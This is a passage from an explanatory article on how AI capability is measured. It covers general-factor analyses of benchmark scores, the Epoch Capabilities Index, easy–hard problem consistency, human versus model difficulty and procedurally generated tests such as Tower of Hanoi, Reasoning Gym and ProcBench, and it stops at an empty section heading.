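In further simulations, this check detected separate abilities about 79% of the time when they correlated at 0.8, but only about a third of the time at 0.9. So the areas might still draw on slightly different abilities. The median rank correlation between models' scores in two areas suggests that they do. It was 0.43, whereas simulations of a single ability gave 0.68 on average, and fewer than 1% of them gave a value as low as 0.43.

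### Is rule-following a separate ability?

A general factor could coexist with a narrower ability to carry out procedures, and two of these studies contain hints of such an ability. In Kearns' preferred statistical model, the third-largest factor loaded on tasks with several steps and a state to keep track of. One of these is a procedural task called tracking shuffled objects, in which people swap objects in a stated order and the AI model has to work out who ends up with what. The factor was present mostly in the largest AI models. It explained 14% of the common variance, compared with 41% for the largest factor, which loaded on simpler counting and parsing, and 36% for the second, which loaded on tasks such as detecting sarcasm.

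Krakauer looked at 19 models on five benchmarks and subtracted the first component. Scores on grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval) still correlated at 0.53, and he calls them an execution group. Scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) correlated at 0.59. Correlations between the two groups were negative, as low as −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He takes this to mean that models gain in one area at the expense of another.

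However, subtracting the first component itself produces negative correlations. If five tests have equal weight in that component, what is left of each model's scores adds up to zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires a negative remainder on at least one other. The average correlation will then be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

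His other analysis avoids this problem by removing only the trend over time. He compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date, and all ten correlations were positive. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, while the weakest correlation, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, was 0.47. Tests of execution therefore resemble each other more than they resemble science questions, but a model that scores well for its release date on one kind of test tends to score well on the other.

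### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some researchers assume a single dimension and measure how well it works. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. This method can place AI models on one capability scale even if they took different benchmarks, as long as enough models overlap across benchmarks. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They say that one number can't fully capture what models can do, and that they chose a single scale for simplicity.

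The fitted values matched the scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also used the capability estimates to predict *time horizons*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for predictions from single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues set aside the test models at random, so the test set probably included both old and new models, which makes prediction easier.

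Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A highly specialised model can score low on the index even if it excels in its field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in Zhu's data, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. A second component, borderline in parallel analysis, had positive weights for agent tasks and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

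Later data make it less likely that this component was noise. Epoch AI re-estimates a model's capability from only its mathematics or only its software benchmarks (*Domain-specific ECI*). If models differed in just one ability, these estimates would differ from the general index only by chance. Yet Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored above their general index on software in most generations. They scored below it in mathematics, although that gap had shrunk to less than one point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

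### Does the general factor just record the calendar?

Release dates, overlapping training text and tuning for well-known benchmarks could all produce a general factor even if the tests shared no underlying ability. Since newer models do better on almost every test, the factor may mostly reflect when a model came out. In Zhu's data, timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in scores on held-out economic benchmarks.

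Release date strengthened the common factor in Krakauer's data but can't have been its only source. If date explained 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and the benchmarks were otherwise unrelated, every pair would correlate at 0.6 and the first component would cover (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68% of the variance. In Krakauer's data, date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of his five benchmarks, but the first component covered 90%. After he removed the trend over time, it still covered 77%, and parallel analysis still kept one factor.

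Zhu's version of this test is less precise. Release date explained about half the variance in the first factor. Removing the release-date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, but the 95% interval for the drop includes zero (−5.3 to 32.7 points). Parallel analysis again kept one factor after the adjustment.

When Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date, the average correlation between his tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size, because the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in a plain factor analysis but 41% in his preferred analysis, which includes size. That analysis also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for flattening near the top. When he rescaled the scores without including size, the three largest factors accounted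 for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and the fall in the average correlation is better evidence for the role of size.

Adjusting for date can also remove too much. Zhu points out that the trend includes real progress, because newer models have better data, algorithms and training methods. Similarly, ten-year-olds beat six-year-olds at both reading and arithmetic, and although age explains much of the correlation, the older children really are better at both. The unadjusted share therefore tends to overstate how much the tests have in common, and the adjusted share may understate it. Zhu notes that leaderboard data can't separate the two.

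Comparing models from the same period avoids some of these difficulties. Krakauer found that the first component of five benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to developers' growing specialisation and says that time trends can't explain it, because each period spans only a few months. But the first period lasted 13 months, more than twice as long as the second, so a trend could have affected its result more.

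Krakauer's most striking figure has the weakest support. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the first period to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The 64% is based on four models. When Krakauer shuffled the data for seven models, the first component reached 64% one time in 20. With four models, four unrelated tests would give a first component of around 60% on average. The 64% is therefore hardly evidence of anything, and Krakauer himself calls the second factor in this period a descriptive observation. Zhu's 2026 data still have one dominant factor.

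Adjusting for release date cannot rule out the other two explanations, shared training text and tuning for known benchmarks, because both also affect models released in the same month. Epoch AI's Claudiness post describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

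The post counts Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If the general factor still predicted its scores, that would favour the deep world. But it is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual, because developers don't publish all their training data.

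A simple test is a more reliable proxy for a complex task if both depend on the same ability, because a developer could then raise scores on the simple test only by improving that shared ability. If the two depend on separate abilities and their scores merely happen to correlate, training on the simple test could raise its scores without improving performance on the complex task. The earlier correlation would then no longer be a reliable basis for predicting that performance.

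### Ranking models that are far apart or close together

If there is a strong general factor, almost any test will rank a wide range of models in roughly the right order. Suppose general ability accounts for 81% of the variance in each of two tests, and factors unique to each test account for the other 19%. Their scores will correlate at 0.81, close to the average in Zhu's data. If scores follow a normal distribution, the two tests will rank about 80% of pairs of models in the same order, and most of the pairs they rank differently will be models of similar ability.

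In a group of models whose general ability varies only a third as much, the variance due to general ability falls to a ninth, from 0.81 to 0.09, while the 0.19 specific to each test stays the same. The correlation drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19) = 0.32. The tests then rank about 60% of pairs of models the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

Epoch AI describes the same effect in its data, where the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Benchmarks whose scores span many years tend to show higher correlations. The time-horizon data, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two in the right order. Fiction.liveBench, a long-text benchmark, covers only models released since December 2024,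 a range narrow enough that benchmarks can rank some of them differently.

Forecast errors also matter more when models have similar scores. In Zhu's predictive test, the plain average of the other benchmarks predicted the held-out one with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. That is small compared with the gap between the weakest and strongest of the 96 configurations, but two leading models from the same month may differ by less.

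Tests also tend to be least precise for the strongest models, because few items are hard enough to separate them. Sharma and colleagues found that their questions from Humanity's Last Exam measured models of moderate ability most precisely. Precision dropped sharply above the level that only the top two or three of their 29 models reached.

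## Do models that solve harder problems also solve the easier ones?

A general factor can put models in roughly the right order without predicting how a given model will do on two particular problems. Necessity means that a model that solves the harder of the two should also solve the easier one. Testing this requires knowing which problem is easier. Pass rates are an unreliable guide because the order of difficulty can change with the models in the sample. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* by building each hard problem from an easy one.

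### Pairs in which one problem contains the other

The ConsisEval benchmark has 732 pairs of easy and hard problems: 298 in mathematics, 164 in programming and 270 in following instructions. The easy problems came from public benchmarks. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each, and human annotators picked the best one and corrected it. The hard problem had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. In one pair, the easy problem is to find how many bedrooms John has if he owns two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard problem adds that every bedroom has two windows, and the task is to find the number of windows.

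Yang and colleagues put each problem to a model repeatedly to estimate its success rate. Their *consistency score* is the chance that the model solves the easy problem, given that it has solved the hard one:

consistency = Σ P(easyᵢ) P(hardᵢ) / Σ P(hardᵢ),

where the sums run over all pairs. If solving the easy problem were strictly necessary, the score would be 100%.

The consistency score indicates how informative a hard success is only when compared with the model's average accuracy on the easy problems. Suppose a model solves the easy problem 100% of the time and the hard one 90% of the time in one pair, and 50% and 10% of the time in another. Its average accuracy on the easy problems is 75%, but its consistency score is (0.90 + 0.05) / 1.00 = 95%, because nearly all its hard successes come from the first pair. If its easy rate were 75% in both pairs, the score would also be 75%, and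 a hard success would give no information about the easy problem.

These are the results for the model with the highest average score, GPT-4 Turbo, and for a much weaker one, Meta's Llama 2 7B:

| Model and subject | Hard problems solved | Easy problems solved | Easy solved, given success on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
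| GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 4.7% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, instructions | 26.6% | 43.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, programming | 10.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo averaged 92.2% across the three subjects. In mathematics, its chance of solving the easy problem was 96.2% overall and 96.8% when it had solved the hard one, so success on the hard problem added almost no information. Failure was more informative, since the figures imply that after failing a hard problem, it solved the easy one about 88% of the time.

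For Llama 2 7B, solving the hard problem was a far better predictor of solving the easy one. In programming, success on the hard problem raised the chance of success on the easy one from 15% to 63%. But the model still failed the easy problem in 37% of the cases where it solved the hard one, so solving the easy problem was less of a requirement for this model. A high consistency score can therefore result from high accuracy alone, and a low score can occur even when success on the two problems is strongly linked.

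A model can also score below 100% without lacking any skill. If it slips at random on one easy problem in ten, it will score 90%. Yang and colleagues estimated that a model with GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in programming would score 93.0% if each easy problem were easier than its partner by the same margin. GPT-4 Turbo actually scored 88.1%. By this rough standard, more than half of its shortfall from 100% would remain even if it found every easy problem easier than its partner.

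They also looked at pairs of mathematics problems in which GPT-4 did better on the hard one. On the easy problems, it had misread questions, used the figure for the wrong day, counted from day one instead of day zero, and made calculation errors. In one case it reached the right answer and then took a further step because the easy problem contained unnecessary information. Solving a problem includes knowing which steps to leave out, so a problem with fewer steps can still require something that the longer one doesn't.

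The scores may be somewhat too high, because the easy problems were public and models may have seen them in training. OpenAI reported that a quarter of HumanEval, the source of the easy programming problems, had leaked into GPT-4's training data. Yang and colleagues also didn't test any people for comparison, but assume that they would score 100% apart from carelessness.

### Elementary questions that strong models miss

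On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models much newer than GPT-4 Turbo on 544 elementary questions. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but keep the task the same. The tasks include sorting a list, editing a string and counting the objects in a picture. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

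Besides ordinary accuracy, Kelly and colleagues report *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and *pass^4*, the chance that all four do. The strictest measure requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all.

| Model | Single attempts | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
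| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They scored 100% when one success anywhere in a family earned full credit, and averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. The 100% score is weak support for that conclusion, because a model can fail one variant every time and still get full credit for the family. Even GPT-6 Luna, which gets a quarter of single attempts wrong, scores 98.5% on this measure.

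The exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because its makers selected for them. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. The results do show that such questions exist and that newer models still miss some of them, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete.

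The exam also does not count order violations directly, because it contains no hard questions. Kelly and colleagues take their examples of success on hard problems from elsewhere, such as AI's part in recent progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids.

Most wrong answers (73%) come from errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, rather than from failures to follow rules. In the 40 families on mathematics and algorithms, which include arithmetic, sorting and editing strings, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right 98.3% of the time, and two Gemini 4 models did so 97.5% of the time. The best models therefore rarely fail procedural tasks of this length, even on questions chosen to trip models up.

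Smaller models do fail the easier problems. GPT-6 Luna got all 16 attempts right in only 30% of the same families. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases of a model making a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result but then gave a different final answer.

A model might pass a hard item and fail an easy one for at least three reasons. It may have made an occasional mistake on something it can usually do. The "easy" item may be easy for people but hard for models. Or the two items may draw on different abilities, and the model is weaker in the one the easy item requires.

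### Random slips

A slip should usually disappear when the model tries again. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of single attempts wrong and fails four attempts in a row at the same question 2.1% of the time, so nearly all its errors are repeated failures on a few questions. GPT-6 Luna gets 25.2% of single attempts wrong but fails four in a row only 14.6% of the time, so slips make up a larger share of its errors.

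Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. The Rasch model can account for occasional failures, since it gives even a strong model some chance of failing an easy item, but it can't easily explain why a strong model would fail the same elementary question all six times.

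How often a model makes mistakes also depends on how long it reasons before answering. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in the mathematics and algorithms families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in the visual families. An evaluator who tested the model only at low effort could conclude that it was unreliable at simple mathematical and algorithmic procedures, although it rarely fails them at high effort.

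People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people attempted each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three people solved. Even on these, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top five models were on the full exam. Nobody asked them to answer every variant four times, so we don't know how many people would get all 16 answers right.

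Repeatedly failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, although a model that lacked the skill the family tests should fail all four. Different models tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed a particular variant, giving wrong answers in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. Independent errors would not cluster this way, so something about that question must make it hard for models, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that it was clear and required the same reasoning as the rest of its family.

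### Questions that are easy for people

Calling a question easy usually means that people find it easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well difficulty for people predicts difficulty for language models, using 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities, answered science questions and transformed pieces of text. For each kind of task, Zhou and colleagues estimated the share of people who would fail, mostly from features such as the number of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram.

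The models' accuracy fell as this measure of human difficulty rose, so people's sense of what is hard somewhat predicted how models would perform. But even on the easiest questions, no model was reliably correct except GPT-4 in science, where it was nearly perfect. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any subject. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

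Zhou and colleagues averaged each result over 15 wordings of the request, so some failures on easy questions reflect awkward phrasing. They mention that a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the user writes the sum with symbols. These models are now old, and current ones make far fewer such errors.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. For each puzzle, they knew how many of 10,000 players had found each word. They compared these figures with results from small and medium-sized models in 39 configurations. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model.

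Some of the mismatches were extreme. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. The models also nearly always missed "loll" and "acai", which more than 80% of players found. Weak models dominate these averages, because 30 of the 39 configurations used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but they can't fully explain the misses. Even if those 30 had missed "data" every time, the other nine, from Anthropic and OpenAI, must have missed it at least 73% of the time for the average to reach 94%.

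The word "data" is certainly in the models' vocabulary, and none of them used a forbidden letter in its final answers, but they failed to produce words that would have fitted. Tuck and Verma suspect that models tend to produce common sequences of letters, but they did not test this explanation. The human success rates may be too high because players could use hints.

Stronger models show a similar pattern on medical examinations. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, compared models with students on 7,485 official questions. Access to these questions is restricted, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. For questions without images, the rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 in the earlier examination and 0.33 in the later one. The leading models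 made so few errors that these correlations would be fairly low even if the two kinds of difficulty were closely related.

Cirkel and colleagues also compared the hardest questions for each group. They counted a question as hard for students if at most 30% of them got it right, and as hard for models if at least two leading models got it wrong. In the earlier examination, 12 of the 93 questions that were hard for models were also hard for students. That is about three times as many as chance would produce, since only 4% of all questions were hard for students. Students averaged 56% on the questions that were hard for models, compared with their usual 71%. Difficulty for students therefore predicts difficulty for models, but only weakly.

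Images widened the difference between people and models. In the earlier examination, students made 1.24 times as many errors per question when there was an image, while the error rates of the three leading proprietary models rose by factors of 7 to 24.

In Humanity's First Exam, the types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Across 19 types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects, where models were weak. Selecting questions that at least one model failed may have contributed to this reversal. Where models are strong, only unusually fiddly questions will make one of them fail, and people are likely to struggle with those too.

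Questions that are easy for people but hard for models don't necessarily stay hard for models. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7%, though they answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. The site has since struck out its claim that people outperform every model. The sentence containing that claim gave a score of 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, about two points below the human average, but a gap that small means little with only nine people. A 2024 finding, based on SimpleBench, that models can't do certain simple things would have been out of date within about two years.

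### Different abilities, or different answer habits

If model A passes only the first of two items and model B passes only the second, one of them has failed the easier item and passed the harder one, whichever item is easier. Many such order violations could mean that the items require different abilities.

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, compared the results of 112 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the questions the weaker one answered correctly and calculated what share the stronger one got wrong. If stronger models could do everything weaker ones can, this share would be close to zero. On two mathematics benchmarks it was well above zero for many pairs, and Yao and colleagues conclude that no single ranking of models can explain the data.

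That conclusion doesn't follow from these shares alone. Suppose a weaker model has a 50% chance of getting each question right and a stronger one has a 70% chance. The stronger model has the better chance on every question, yet it would still miss about 30% of those the weaker model gets right. Ruling out a single ability would require showing that the shares are larger than slips can explain.

Yao and colleagues also fitted the two-parameter model and let each item's discrimination take any value. Many items had values near or below zero. A negative value means that stronger models are less likely to answer correctly, which should not happen if the questions are sound and measure a single ability. But wrong answer keys and lucky guesses can have the same effect. The fit also looks poor. It predicted that nearly all models would agree on a large share of items, but all models agreed on only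 80 of 3,000.

Their own method places models and questions in a shared space with many dimensions. A question's direction represents its topic, and its distance from the centre represents its difficulty. A model can be strong in one direction and weak in another. Predictions for test questions improved as they added dimensions, up to about 256, when about 75% of the predictions were correct. This is better evidence that a single number leaves something out, though the extra dimensions need not be abilities.

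Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined what such extra dimensions consist of. LSIRM, the latent space item response model, adds a map to the Rasch model. Every AI model m and every item i has a position on it, and the log-odds of a correct answer are

θₘ + βᵢ − dₘᵢ,

where θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the item is, and d is the distance between them on the map. Two models with the same θ can therefore do well on different items. Luo and colleagues fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard.

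Among those models, a small version of Microsoft's Phi-3 got 3,253 items right and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,239. On 2,158 items, one model was right and the other wrong. This isn't strong evidence that they have different abilities, because two models that each pass 56% of equally hard items would disagree on about 2,830 of them by chance. The results for separate tasks are more convincing. The Phi model got 92% of questions on adjective order right, compared with 56% for DeepSeek, while on geometric shapes it got 22% and DeepSeek 56%. With 250 questions per task, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

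Differences like these can still come from answering habits, and much of the map did reflect such habits. In a task called Web of Lies, where the model has to work out whether somebody is telling the truth, one model correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse. A model that always says "Yes" will pass the hardest "Yes" questions and fail the easiest "No" questions, so it will produce many order violations unrelated to skill. Ali's letter preferences had the same effect on a smaller scale.

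Luo and colleagues then gave every model a separate term for each correct answer, so that a general tendency to answer "Yes" would no longer count as a difference in ability. This removed much of the grouping by answer from the map. When they left these terms out of the models' scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because in a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar correction lowered the ranking's rank correlation with one based on the full text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88.

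Some differences between models remained after the correction. In a sample of 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them with and without the map. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials, even when they already accounted for each model's performance by task and by correct answer. The map must therefore capture something beyond differences between whole tasks and habits of answering. But the hidden results came from the same models and items as the rest, so the gain might not carry over to new models. It also doesn't show which abilities are involved, if any.

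### A hierarchy of agent skills

The idea of an order also appears in research on agents. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested 12 models as customer-support agents for a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. The best of them, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. From the failures, Ritchie and colleagues derived five levels of ability:

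1. Tool use: calling the right tool with the right inputs.
2. Planning: breaking a task into steps.
3. Adaptability: changing course when something doesn't work.
4. Groundedness: keeping to the facts of the situation.
5. Common sense: drawing conclusions that nobody has spelled out.

In a tool use example, a model entered "gold", a customer's loyalty tier, as the customer's ID number. In an adaptability example, several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't stock it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the result as odd and searched another way. In a common sense example, a customer asked for a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, but GPT-5 didn't identify this as a return.

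Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, and stronger ones at the last two. We would expect this pattern whether or not agents had to master the levels in order. An agent that calls the wrong tool at the start often never reaches the point where it would need common sense, so a lack of common sense may not show up in its failures.

Suppose every task requires correct tool use and then common sense. One model uses the tools correctly in 60% of tasks and another in 95%, and both show common sense in 60% of the tasks where they use the tools correctly. The weaker model fails 40% of tasks at tool use and 24% at common sense, while the stronger fails 5% and 38%. Common-sense errors therefore make up 38% of the weaker model's failures and 88% of the stronger model's, although the two models are equally good at common sense.

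Ritchie and colleagues report clusters of failures, but they didn't test whether models that pass a higher level of their hierarchy also pass the lower ones. They also don't give the number of failures per model at each level. Some of their examples involve more than one level. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an email address for a customer, a failure of groundedness, and then recovered when the search found nothing. They write that development is "not strictly linear" and that even leading models sometimes make basic errors with tools. They recommend using the hierarchy to help diagnose failures.

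Testing the levels separately could show whether they form an order. For instance, an evaluator could give the correct search results to agents that often misuse tools and ask only for the conclusion. If these agents answered correctly, tool use would be necessary for finishing the task but not for having common sense.

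## What do procedurally generated tests measure, and how well do they resist contamination?

To test a simple skill on its own, evaluators need many questions that models haven't seen before. A program can generate almost any number of these questions and check the answers. However, new questions prevent only one of three kinds of contamination. Generated tests also vary in how much they measure rule-following.

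### How a generator works

A generator starts from a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices, so the same seed produces the same questions. A template or set of rules turns those choices into a question, and difficulty settings limit the choices, for example by setting how many numbers a list may contain. A *solver* works out the correct answer. A *checker* then either compares the model's answer with the solver's or tests whether the model's answer meets the conditions in the question.

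Tower of Hanoi is a common example. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A recursive solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a recursive solver like this to produce its answers.

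| Disks | Fewest moves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

The rules and the method are the same in every row, but each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) checks Tower of Hanoi answers with a program that plays through the model's moves. The program rejects any move that takes a disk from an empty peg, takes a disk that isn't on top, or puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and then checks that the final position matches the goal. It accepts a solution that is longer than necessary, but a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

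Some settings change the solution method as well as the number of steps. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) uses three to seven disks in its easy version of the puzzle and five to ten in its hard version, with three or four pegs in both. The formula above holds only for three pegs. A fourth peg cuts the shortest solution for ten disks from 1,023 moves to 49, but that solution requires a different method. A "hard" puzzle with ten disks and four pegs therefore takes fewer moves than an "easy" one with six disks and three pegs, which takes 63.

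A generator can also supply enough items to measure rare errors. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a 100-item test, so evaluators could easily confuse it with one that is right 99.9% of the time. On 1,000 items, the first model would make about ten errors and the second about one. The checker has to be more reliable than the models. If it wrongly rejected one in 200 correct answers, the better model would appear to make about six errors in 1,000.

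### What the main collections measure

Reasoning Gym, the library that Stojanovski and colleagues describe, has more than 100 task generators, with checkers for the answers. They class 32 as algorithms, including procedural tasks such as sorting numbers, spelling a word backwards and reading a grid of numbers in a spiral. Another 18 are games such as Sudoku, where the model usually has to search for a solution. Others require the model to infer a rule from examples. A model's average score across the library therefore combines rule-following with several other skills.

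On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 40.3%. From the easy to the hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 25.6 points on algorithms and 71.9 points on code, though the code category has only two generators.

Many hard settings only make the task longer. The lists to sort have 50 to 100 numbers instead of three to ten, and the grids can have 2,500 entries instead of 100. Other settings also change the kind of question, and at least one has a misleading name: in the quantum lock puzzle, the "difficulty" value is 10 in the easy version and 5 in the hard one. Evaluators should therefore measure how hard a setting is for models instead of relying on its label.

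ProcBench, the 2024 collection that includes the letter-deletion puzzle, is closer to a pure test of rule-following. Its generator supplies every intermediate state as well as the final answer, and Fujisawa and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct only if all the states were right:

| Model | 2–6 steps | 7–16 steps | 17–25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.6% | 56.3% | 33.3% |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
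| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 28.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 22.1% | 11.5% |

Models don't always rank in the same order on ProcBench's short puzzles as on its long ones. OpenAI's o1-mini beat o1-preview on the short puzzles and lost to it on the long ones. Fujisawa and colleagues tested seven models, which form 21 pairs, and 17 of those pairs have the same order on short and long puzzles. GPT-4o converted every answer into a standard format before it was checked, and this step may have introduced some of the errors counted against the models.

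GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turns grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates and varies details such as names and numbers. Comparing a model's scores on the original and new versions can suggest how much it relied on having seen the originals. But the model still has to work out which operations to use, because a word problem doesn't state how to solve it.

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a model the rules of an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and ask whether the rules can produce the string. Suppose S can become A B, B can become A B or "y", and A can become "x". Starting from S, these rules produce "x x y" but not "y x", because every string they produce ends in "y". The RELIC generator draws rules like these at random. Petty and colleagues made 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

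Of eight models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 70.4% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Several models did well on small grammars, but all eight fell to about chance as the number of rules that replace one symbol with two others approached 500.

Some grammars were much harder than others of similar size. The same grammars were hard for most models, so the difficulty came from something in the grammars that the size settings don't capture. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, probably because they answered "yes" to nearly every long string. As with the "Yes" and "No" models in the previous section, a bias toward one answer can look like a difference in which grammars are hard.

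Petty and colleagues also found that models cut their work short on long strings. Standard solution methods take about eight times as much work when a string doubles in length, but the models' reasoning grew slowly, peaked at around a tenth of the allowed length, and then became shorter. GPT-5 classified the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models and found that they increasingly replaced derivations with guesses. A low score on long strings may therefore reflect unfinished work as much as an inability to apply the rules.

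More recent collections have extended the approach to images. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators that produce images and questions about them. It was built for training models, as were several text-only libraries it names, including SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

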